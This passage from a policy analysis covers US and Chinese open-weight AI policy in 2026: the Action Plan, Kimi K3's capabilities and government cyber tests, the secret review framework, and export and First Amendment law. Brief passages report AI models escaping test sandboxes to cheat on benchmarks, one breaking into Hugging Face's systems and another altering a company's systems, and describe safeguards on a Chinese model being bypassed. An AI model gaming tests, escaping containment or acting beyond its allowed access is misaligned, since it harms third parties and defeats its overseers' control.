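The section does not define American values. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House asks federal agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", and asks government testers to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Those measures might affect how a model behaves at release, but anyone who can train the censorship out of Qwen can also train out whatever values an American company puts in. NTIA conceded in 2024 that applications built on American weights would not necessarily preserve democratic values.

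The plan leaves the decision "whether and how to release an open or closed model" fundamentally to the developer, and gives the government the job of creating a "supportive environment". Lambert took this to mean that officials would mostly leave the big companies alone, and that public money should go to organisations with no commercial reason to hold models back. The administration thus chose not to use publication as a control point, though the plan is not law and does not rule out doing so later. China's State Council took much the same position a month later in its AI Plus opinions.

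Most of the recommended actions are about computing power. A start-up or laboratory that wants a thousand top chips often has to sign a two- or three-year contract to get a good price, according to Lambert. The White House proposed to help develop spot and forward markets for computing, like those for oil or grain. On a forward market, a university could agree today on a price for a month of computing next spring.

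The White House also wanted to expand the National AI Research Resource and make it permanent. This pilot programme gives academics computing time, data and access to models. Lambert supported the plan but doubted that it would produce a strong open model. The programme gives modest amounts of computing time to many researchers, whereas training a large model takes a great many chips in one place.

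The remaining actions were to develop a new national research strategy and to have NTIA "convene stakeholders" to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. Lambert welcomed the idea but expected it to be hard to carry out. He thought American companies published so few open models largely because doing so had little business value. Adoption by small businesses might not change that, since they can download a free model without paying its developer.

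### What came of it

The plan sets no budget or deadline for any of the five actions. CSET stressed at the time that the plan's main items were proposals, limited to what federal agencies could do with their existing tools. President Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, on data centre permits, "woke AI" in government and AI exports, but none was specifically about open models. The export order comes closest, because it set up a programme to sell allies complete packages of American hardware, software and models, though those models could be open or closed.

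Some funding followed the plan in August 2025, when the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million, about half from each, for the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for scientists. Government testers have also evaluated Chinese models, including Kimi K3. The promise of cheaper computing looks less fulfilled. A year after the plan, companies that support open models were still asking policymakers to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers. The hope that American open models would become global standards had no dedicated programme and depended on companies choosing to publish good models.

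The White House was more definite about encouraging AI use. In the plan, it calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry and criticises hospitals and other large organisations for adopting AI too slowly. It wants the Defense Department to look for workflows to automate and to make successful automation permanent as quickly as practicable. A rule that kept a person involved in each decision would hinder these goals, as it would China's AI Plus targets, whether the model was open or closed.

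The plan also shows how the US government might respond to an international version of such a rule. The White House objects that too many international bodies have advocated "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or have let Chinese companies shape their standards. It tells American diplomats to argue for approaches that promote innovation. The US might accept a narrow rule, such as one on nuclear launch. It would probably reject a general duty to keep people in charge of business decisions, for reasons that have little to do with published weights.

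### Standards, dependence and the gap

NTIA and the White House were relying on a theory that when many people build on the same model, its technical conventions eventually become standard and its users look first to the same developer for the next version. A company in Jakarta that adopts an open model, for example, retrains it on local data, writes software around its input format and hires people who know its quirks. Cloud providers tune their machines to it. Other developers publish tools for it, which makes it attractive to the next company.

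On this theory, if a government discourages its own companies from publishing models, foreign users adopt another country's models, and that country gains the influence. NTIA also described how openness could reduce US influence. If other states restricted open models while the United States did not, those states might be better placed to set the terms of AI regulation, because governments still deciding how to regulate tend to copy existing rules.

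The record supports the part of the theory about the gap. Many users cannot or will not send their data to a closed service, so a company does not gain them as users by keeping its model closed. As American companies kept their best models closed, Chinese models became the base for most new variants on Hugging Face.

The same record casts doubt on the claim that open models create dependence. Qwen overtook Meta's Llama, once the most downloaded family of models, even though Llama had the tools and user habits that should have kept people from switching. If users could leave Llama that easily, they can leave Qwen too. Supporters of open models also tell businesses that open weights protect them from being locked into a single provider, which is hard to reconcile with telling the government that open weights will tie other countries to American technology.

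Both claims can be partly true. A downloaded model keeps working without its developer, but a user who wants a better one next year depends on somebody publishing it. Users may also depend on the chips, cloud services and support they buy with the model, as Huawei's customers in South Africa do. An American open model could therefore give the United States real influence as part of a larger package, but the weights alone probably give it much less than "geostrategic value" suggests.

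The theory matters for limits on delegation because officials believe it, or at least act on it. A government that expects China to fill any gap will not agree to restrict its own publishers unless China does the same. It has much less reason to refuse a rule for the banks and hospitals that use the models, because such a rule applies wherever the weights come from.

### The industry letter and the American releases of 2026

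The theory gained powerful backers on July 24, 2026, about a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter that asks policymakers to support open models and avoid "premature restrictions" on them. Fortune (2026) named Nvidia and Microsoft as its leaders. The copy on Nvidia's website has 25 signatories. In *Open letters about AI development*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that there were 235 by August 2. He thought the letter was clearly meant to prevent open models from being banned or limited in the name of safety.

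The signatories argue that open weights let organisations match "the right model to the right job at the right cost", and that competition among many developers spreads the gains from AI. They want the United States to bring AI into the daily work of factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms. They ask for public investment in computing power, shared datasets and testing tools.

They also defend distillation, the common technique of using one model's outputs to help train another. Administration officials had accused Chinese companies of using it to copy American frontier models. In the letter, they propose dealing with unlawful copying through targeted legal and commercial measures, without restricting distillation itself.

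Many of the signatories stand to gain from open-weight models. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers. Software companies such as Replit and Perplexity can bargain harder with OpenAI and Anthropic if a good free model exists. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position. This applies to the opponents too. Anthropic, which sells closed models and was preparing to go public, did not sign. Mistral, SAP and Nokia also signed, but they are not American and are unlikely to have a strong interest in specifically American leadership.

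OpenAI and Google signed within days, which is harder to explain because they sell mostly closed models. But signing required little of them, since the letter does not oblige anyone to publish a model.

Some American companies did publish open models in 2026. Google released its small Gemma 4 models, and on December 1 Amazon released Ergo, which it pitched as an American alternative to Chinese models. That pitch may appeal to the larger companies that Lambert says hesitated to adopt Chinese models.

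### Did promotion run ahead of safety?

Critics accept many of the benefits but object that the government promoted open models without deciding what to do about a dangerous one. The plan's open-model section supports their objection, since it sets no test that a model should pass before release and no capability level at which officials would ask a developer to wait. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that this omission matters more as models improve, because publication is irreversible. NTIA's approach of monitoring and then responding has the same weakness, because if monitoring reveals a danger after a model is published, officials can act only on the next one.

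An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argues that government safety reviews should cover open-weight models, despite the common objection that users can remove the safeguards. The article says that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning the models or distilling them into new ones, and that this does not justify leaving safeguards out. It concedes that reviews are effective only if the government bans models that fail.

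That reply works better for safeguards than for the ban. The article itself quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world in minutes and that an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. A review before publication would avoid the first problem, because the weights would still be on the developer's machines. But it would not solve the second, because the strongest open models come from China and an American review would mostly cover weaker ones.

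The critics overlook parts of the plan. In its security chapter, the White House asks government testers to evaluate whether frontier models could help with weapons and cyberattacks. CSET also notes a proposal that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. This screening works regardless of which model gave an attacker the design, so it is a sensible precaution when model weights are public. There is no equivalent check on a company that quietly lets its software make decisions, because the company doesn't have to order anything from a supplier who could refuse.

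The letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models that they can inspect and run themselves. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure.

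That same month, according to Axios, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself. The incident supports the claim that defenders need open models. It is weaker evidence that publishing them makes the world safer overall, because an attacker can download the same model and remove its refusals.

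*The Open-Weight Paradox* offers a more general defence of publication. It compares weights to encryption software, which spreads too easily for export controls to contain, and argues that closing access alone would push the problem to where governments can see less of it. It still proposes some government action, including making companies that distribute open models commercially bear a proportionate share of the liability for foreseeable harm. This would give those companies a reason to be careful, but would give none to people who download the weights for private use.

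The strength of the supporters' case depends on how capable the model is. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, then apply their framework to the most advanced open models. But the sentence they cite covers only models "not capable enough to be dangerous", and even for those models, according to the report, the judgment depends on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. The signatories of the industry letter oppose only "premature" restrictions, but they do not say how capable a model would have to be before a restriction was timely.

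## Kimi K3 and the capability of published models

How much people can delegate to a model they run themselves depends on how capable the published models are. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. An upgraded version, K3.1 Pro, followed in October and was still the highest-scoring open-weight model in early December.

### What Kimi K3 can do

K3 uses only about 4 percent of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, or 104 billion according to Kimi's model card. Most layers contain 896 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks 16 of them for each piece of text. Each answer therefore takes much less computation than the model's size suggests, but the whole model still has to fit in memory, which is why it needs at least eight top accelerators.

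The licence places few conditions on most users. When it released the weights, Kimi said that anyone could download K3 and use it free for internal work or in products for end users. Large hosting businesses need a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed. A bank could therefore put K3 in charge of its loan decisions without negotiating with Moonshot.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* advertises long engineering sessions with "minimal human oversight". In one of the company's tests, K3 and other models each had up to 24 hours alone in an isolated computing environment to speed up the low-level programs that run on AI chips. K3 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Late in K3's development, an early version did most of the team's own work on speeding up such programs. Moonshot chose which tests to show and conceded that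 both closed models were stronger overall, but it had clearly given K3 a large part of a specialist's job.

In August, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A company that gives a day's work to a downloaded copy of such a model has to build its own barriers and check that they hold, because no provider is monitoring that copy.

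### The government test of K3's hacking ability

Before Moonshot published the weights, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well K3 could attack computer systems. These tests are relevant to delegation as well as crime, because a model that breaks into a network has to carry out a long plan without a person deciding each step.

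*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model is told about a flaw and has to write code that exploits it. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, and the last stage is running any code the attacker likes on the target. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at such work. But K3 never reached the last stage, which the strongest models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

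The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps and would keep a human expert busy for roughly 20 hours. Here are the averages, and how often each model finished:

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Most capable US closed models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 in 10 attempts for the best two |

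UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. The test used a simulated network with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company with a competent security team would be harder to attack.

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. They didn't need to do this for K3, because its safeguards never stopped it from attempting a task. The scores therefore understate how useful K3 is to an ordinary criminal compared with the closed models, whose safeguards a criminal can't switch off.

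### How far behind the published models are

Also in July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, then found a closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between the two release dates. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

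AISI puts less weight on the longer attacks because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not keep a long plan going. The second explanation would matter more for delegation, since it would apply to long jobs of any kind. AISI made this estimate before K3's weights were released and did not include K3 in it.

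Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied a similar method to general ability, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. By December 3, the gap for K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

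Several other groups have tried to measure the gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch index of cyber ability. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 with its own tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, an evaluation group, on the length of tasks that models can handle.

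| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Index of cyber ability, with GLM-5.3 as the top open model | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Index of general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Index of general ability, K3.1 Pro on December 3 | About 3 months |

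It's unclear from these figures whether open models are further behind on hacking than on other work. Epoch's two indexes suggest they are. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February 2026 but only as good overall as one from December 2025.

The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Perhaps some open models do well on public tests because their developers trained them on similar questions. All these measures also count from the date a closed model goes on sale, although its developer may have had an equally capable model months earlier.

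Mozilla's is the most useful of these for delegation. METR rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla calculates that a lag of 4.4 months lets the best closed model handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one. If the closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the open model can manage one of about seven hours. A business would need a success rate well above 50 percent, so the tasks it could safely hand over are much shorter than these. But assessing a loan application is a short task, and for short tasks it makes little difference whether a bank uses an open or a closed model.

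This is why a gap in months can be misleading. Someone defending a network against the newest attacks has that long to prepare, so the gap matters a great deal to them. It matters much less to an employer who wants to automate a routine decision, because once a published model is good enough for that job, the employer can keep using it however far ahead the closed models get.

Published models are also cheap. A full run of the simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 with either Claude model, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. V4-Pro did not get as far in the attack, so its cost is not directly comparable. Still, price may well matter more than a small difference in ability to a company with a million similar decisions to make. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert expects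 open models to be used increasingly for repetitive automation, including in business back offices.

### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published the weights on November 4. This time it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do.

Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts by comparing the model with a version trained without them. Constantin reports that on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the unfiltered version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the published one 81 percent. K3 had solved 33.3 percent.

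Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the published model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. This is probably because finding and exploiting a software flaw is mostly ordinary programming. A model that can read a large body of code, form a theory about what is wrong with it, run a test and try again has most of what an attacker needs, and Moonshot was not going to remove those abilities from a model it sells to programmers. Filtering probably works better for dangers that depend on specialised facts, as in biology.

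Even so, Moonshot's decision shows that a developer can leave a skill out of an open model before publishing it and still release a very competitive product. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone who wants to restore the skill also has to gather training material and train a very large model on it.

One company's restraint does not bind the others. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so an attacker who found K3.1 Pro inadequate could download that model instead. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with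 Z.AI and has an interest in making open releases look reckless, though they acknowledge that defenders can use the same abilities. For this kind of filtering to protect anyone, governments would have to get every leading publisher to adopt it at about the same time.

None of this limits delegation, and the same release made delegation more attractive. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes further training across hundreds of areas of work and reports gains in coding, financial research and other tasks for agents. In one demonstration, the model developed a simulation of a walking human body. It ran experiments, worked out why the figure kept falling over and revised the controller until it could walk for 11 seconds. On Moonshot's test of factual accuracy, the share of false claims fell from 23.4 percent for K3 to 8.3 percent.

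All these improvements make it more reasonable to let the model do a job unsupervised. Moonshot could hardly have filtered them out, because they come from the careful reading, reasoning and instruction-following that customers want from the model.

### Whether companies will keep publishing their best models

In mid-November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled the models of Anthropic and OpenAI (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*). Alibaba withheld the weights without any government ordering it to, as it had with Qwen 3.6 earlier in the year.

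Companies have a commercial reason to withhold their models. Once a company publishes a model, every cloud provider can sell access to it, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the chips. This leaves the developer a thinner margin from which to recover the cost of training. Lambert also thinks closed developers may pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback, which developers don't get from copies that other people run. He thinks the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

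Moonshot is somewhere between an open and a closed developer. It was the only seller of K3 for 11 days and of K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it released the weights. It also offers a faster version of K3.1 Pro through its own service and wants an agreement with large hosts. A developer in this position could gradually become closed. If the head start grew from 12 days to six months, the company could still call its models open even though its best model at any given time would be closed.

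Companies could therefore stop publishing their best models for commercial reasons before any government restricts them. Commercial pressure seems less likely to end publication altogether. A company that is behind has little to lose by giving away a model that few people would pay for, and it may win users, investors and talent from a leader that has stopped publishing its own. Shortages of chips and foreign customers' distrust still give Chinese start-ups reasons to publish. Amazon, which released Ergo as Alibaba was turning away from openness, earns money from renting out servers whichever model its customers choose.

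If that happens, published models will keep improving but will lag further behind closed ones. Closed providers could then see the most demanding kinds of delegation and cut them off if necessary, so a rule aimed at those kinds could be enforced through the providers. This would not help with routine decisions, because a bank that has already downloaded K3.1 Pro can keep using it. Other governments also could not rely on companies to keep their models closed. Alibaba has changed its mind twice in a year, and it could publish Qwen4-Max at any time if it thought that would be better for business.

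## US policy in 2026: exempting American open models, restricting Chinese ones

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration began asking American developers to let it test their most capable models before release. According to people briefed on the plan, it exempted developers who publish their weights. Meanwhile, officials were looking for ways to discourage Americans from using Chinese open-weight models. The two policies are hard to reconcile as safety measures, since nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published, whoever made it. They make more sense as a way to help American developers compete with Chinese ones.

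### From the June order to the August framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The Next Web reported that an earlier draft required a 90-day government review, but AI companies objected and the White House made the review voluntary and shortened it to at most 30 days.

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, Trump gave officials 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models did well enough to be "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a framework through which developers could give the government early access to those models. The 30 days end when a model is released to "other trusted partners", such as companies that operate critical infrastructure, so the public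 might wait longer.

The order does not distinguish open models from closed ones, but Trump added that the section on testing authorised no mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part or if officials defined covered models narrowly.

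Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed it could get a model taken off the market anyway. It told Anthropic in a confidential letter that the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. They came back on July 1. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls what has emerged a "de facto" licensing system.

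On August 4, White House staff presented the finished framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers models that are closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. The sources said that officials had not clearly defined the last two conditions. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access.

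The accounts agree that open-weight models are exempt but differ on which ones. In the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) describes an exemption for models made by American companies. The definition Axios' sources gave would exempt open models from any country. This makes little practical difference, because Moonshot and DeepSeek were unlikely to volunteer their models to the NSA.

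The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials at the same meeting told industry they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. She also reports that Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had filed a freedom of information request for the framework's text. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right called for publication in September. Conner noted that the administration had still not released the framework by mid-October. Until it does, outsiders can't check how officials worded the exemption or whether they have since changed it.

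### Why officials left open models out

The White House declined to comment on the framework to Axios, so the reasons for the exemption are partly guesswork. According to TechCentral.ie, the likely aim was to help the United States compete with China. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. Nvidia's contact with the administration is consistent with that explanation. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet members the week before the briefing, according to Mitchell, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia staff attended the meetings themselves.

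The Diffusion rule's exemption relied on the fact that export rules do not cover published technology. That reason doesn't explain this exemption, because testers would examine a model before publication, while its weights were still on the developer's machines. Axios' sources also described a separate clause stating that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release, which would have been enough to protect published weights from government interference. The administration went further and gave up testing before release, the only time a developer can still decide not to publish.

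Governments can also feasibly test an open model before its release. American and British government testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, even though Moonshot is a Chinese company and had no duty to wait for them.

A better defence of the exemption is that it made little difference at first. The strongest open-weight models were Chinese, so a framework limited to state-of-the-art models would probably have excluded the American ones anyway. But this also means that officials did not need an exemption, since a capability threshold would have excluded the weaker open models and still covered a strong one.

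MacCarthy gives an example of what the exemption could let through. During a security test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 model reached the internet because a contractor had set up the test wrongly, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported definition, that decision would take the new version out of the framework however capable it was. (Ramkumar's sources thought Meta might escape review even for closed models, because only the most powerful ones were likely to qualify.)

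This is the clearest American case of a government designing a limit to fit its open-weight strategy. The administration considered hacking ability dangerous enough to justify examining closed models before release, but it exempted open-weight models, which no one can withdraw once they are released.

Some of the companies that should benefit are uneasy. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". In a post quoted by TechCentral.ie, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, made the opposite complaint, that a framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies. Both could be right, since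 a review can burden a company before release and help it sell the model afterwards.

### A limit on release, with nothing about delegation

The framework concerns testing before release. The NSA's benchmark measures whether a model can attack computer systems. The day after the test, a bank could still hand its lending over to a model that scored low, and it could do the same with a high-scoring model once the 30 days were over.

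If anything, Trump's order encourages delegation. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for cyber defence, including covered frontier models where appropriate. To keep up with an automated attack, defenders usually have to let software act without waiting for a person.

A related memorandum that Trump issued on June 5 comes closest to a rule on human control. According to the Congressional Research Service, he wanted the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Like the similar language in China's AI plans, this would not prevent an army from letting a perfectly steerable system choose targets.

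One part of the order does regulate how people use AI. Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, and he made no exception for people who run open-weight models. Nvidia seems to have had little reason to ask for one, because a prosecutor has to prove the break-in whichever model the defendant used, and the rule does not affect who may publish weights. A law requiring a person to approve each loan refusal would work in much the same way.

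Copying the August definition into such a law could still create a loophole. Suppose Congress required human approval only when a bank used a "covered" closed model. A bank could avoid the requirement by downloading K3.1 Pro, and other banks would then have a reason to do the same. The exemption would shift delegated decisions to the machines that outsiders are least able to observe. Lawmakers can avoid this by specifying which decisions people must make, regardless of the type of model used.

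### Measures against Chinese open models

American governments have so far acted against Chinese AI mainly by restricting their own use of it. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025, and in the defence authorisation act for 2026 Congress told the Pentagon to remove the company's AI from its systems. A main worry was that DeepSeek's app sends data to China, which a copy of its model on an American server does not do. These measures leave private companies free to download the model.

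In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader measure that would have banned importing AI from China or exporting it there, including open models. Just Security objected at the time that controlling exports of open models would force developers to check who their users were, which would defeat the purpose of publishing the weights.

Kimi K3 revived the argument in July 2026. Administration officials complained increasingly loudly that Chinese companies had used distillation to copy American models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warning that "open source is not open season on American IP". It treats this as a trade argument about theft and dumping, and finds that argument more plausible than the claim that free models will destroy the incentive to invest in better ones.

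Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes several measures that the administration had considered:

| Measure | Intended effect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on hosting, in an executive order considered in 2025 | American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches | Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware |
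| Adding developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List | Cut off access without a licence | Downloads, on the usual reading of the list |
| Supply-chain restrictions | Keep Chinese models out of American systems | Copies outside the systems that officials name |
| A public advisory from the NSA and the national cyber director's office | Discourage use | Anyone who ignores the advice |

The Entity List is the tool least suited to restricting Chinese open models. It bars anyone from sending listed foreign companies goods or technology covered by American export rules without a licence. It doesn't stop someone in the United States from downloading Kimi K3, because that person is receiving technology rather than sending it. The Commerce Department added Zhipu, now called Z.AI, to the list in January 2025, and the company has continued to publish models for anyone to download.

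A listing could still reduce Moonshot's revenue from American hosts, even though its weights would remain freely available to everyone else. Moonshot wants large hosting businesses to sign an agreement with it, and an American cloud company would be more cautious about working closely with a listed partner. The cloud company's engineers might need a licence before they could send Moonshot a technical fix.

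None of this amounted to a general ban on Chinese open models. In early August, Axios called their treatment "far from resolved". In late October, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* said that any company with servers could still offer them, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI. The threat of restrictions seems to have helped open models more than it hurt them. MacCarthy says that the industry campaign began as a defence against limits on Chinese models and "overshot its mark" by winning open models a complete exemption from safety review.

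The administration's treatment of closed models may also have helped the Chinese companies. Senate Democrats argued in August that the administration's unclear policy was driving American businesses to cheaper Chinese AI (Gioino, 2026). The lower price would attract those businesses anyway, but companies that lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days in June had also learned that Washington could interrupt their supplier without warning. They could run a Chinese model on their own servers, where nobody else could switch it off.

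### What export law covers

American export rules do not apply to technology or software that a developer has made public without restricting how people share it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this exception to one for "informational materials" in sanctions law, and explains that both protect free access to information. A developer can therefore take model weights outside the rules by posting them for anyone to download.

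Closed weights have no such protection. Sending them to an office in London would be an export, and giving them to a foreign engineer in California could be a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to the engineer's home country.

The letter to Anthropic went beyond both cases, because customers who use Fable 5 receive answers to their prompts but never the model's weights. The essay casts doubt on whether this is a "release" of technology, which a deemed export requires. BIS, the bureau that administers the export rules, wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology was not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

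The government could reasonably reply that distillation makes access to a model almost as good as having its weights, since a foreign laboratory could train a rival on the model's answers. But the rules on deemed exports already exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct something like the original source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make every chatbot answer one. The company Legion Legaltech raised related objections in a lawsuit on June 23.

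The government had the most practical power over Anthropic's hosted models because Anthropic could turn them off, but its legal authority over them was doubtful. Its legal authority is clearest when someone transfers closed weights abroad. It has little practical power or legal authority over weights that a developer has already published.

Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, "but only at the right chokepoints". The law leaves a few possible chokepoints. Officials can control the transfer of unpublished weights, which may matter if a company shares a model with foreign partners before release. They can also restrict exports of advanced chips, which are physical goods and clearly covered by the rules, though this does little about a model that fits on a laptop. Cloud computing is a harder case because BIS has treated it as a service, so controlling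 foreigners' access to rented American chips may need clearer authority from Congress.

These controls might keep a foreign army from getting a powerful model or the means to run it, but officials could not use them to learn whether a bank's employees approve its loan refusals.

To restrict Chinese models, the government needs authority over imports. The Harvard essay considers an executive order on foreign threats to American information technology, but rejects it as a basis for the Anthropic letter because the order deals with imports and foreign adversaries. That makes the order a much better fit for Kimi K3. But it relies on emergency powers that Congress barred presidents from using against informational materials, and a court might decide that published weights are informational materials. Judges blocked Trump's 2020 attempt to ban TikTok partly because of that bar. Congress later passed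 its own TikTok law, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025. A lasting ban on Chinese weights would probably also require an act of Congress.

### Licensing or banning publication

Congress could also try to require a licence to publish a powerful model. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections either way.

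The nearest precedent is encryption software, whose export the government restricted in the 1990s. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because programmers can read source code, but a person who opens a file of 2.8 trillion numbers learns almost nothing from it. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a judge might care more about that purpose than about whether the file is readable.

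If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint, which American courts treat with particular suspicion. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to act within a short, fixed time, and to go to court themselves and prove that a ban was justified. A licensing system for weights could meet similar standards by setting a 30-day deadline, publishing its criteria and giving developers a quick appeal to a judge.

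The August framework would do badly on that measure if Congress simply made it compulsory and extended it to open models. Because its benchmark is classified and its terms are secret, a developer could hardly prove that its model fell below the threshold.

The constitutional difficulty arises with rules that apply when a model is published. It would not affect a law about loan refusals, because such a law restricts what a bank does to its customers and places no restriction on the model's publisher.

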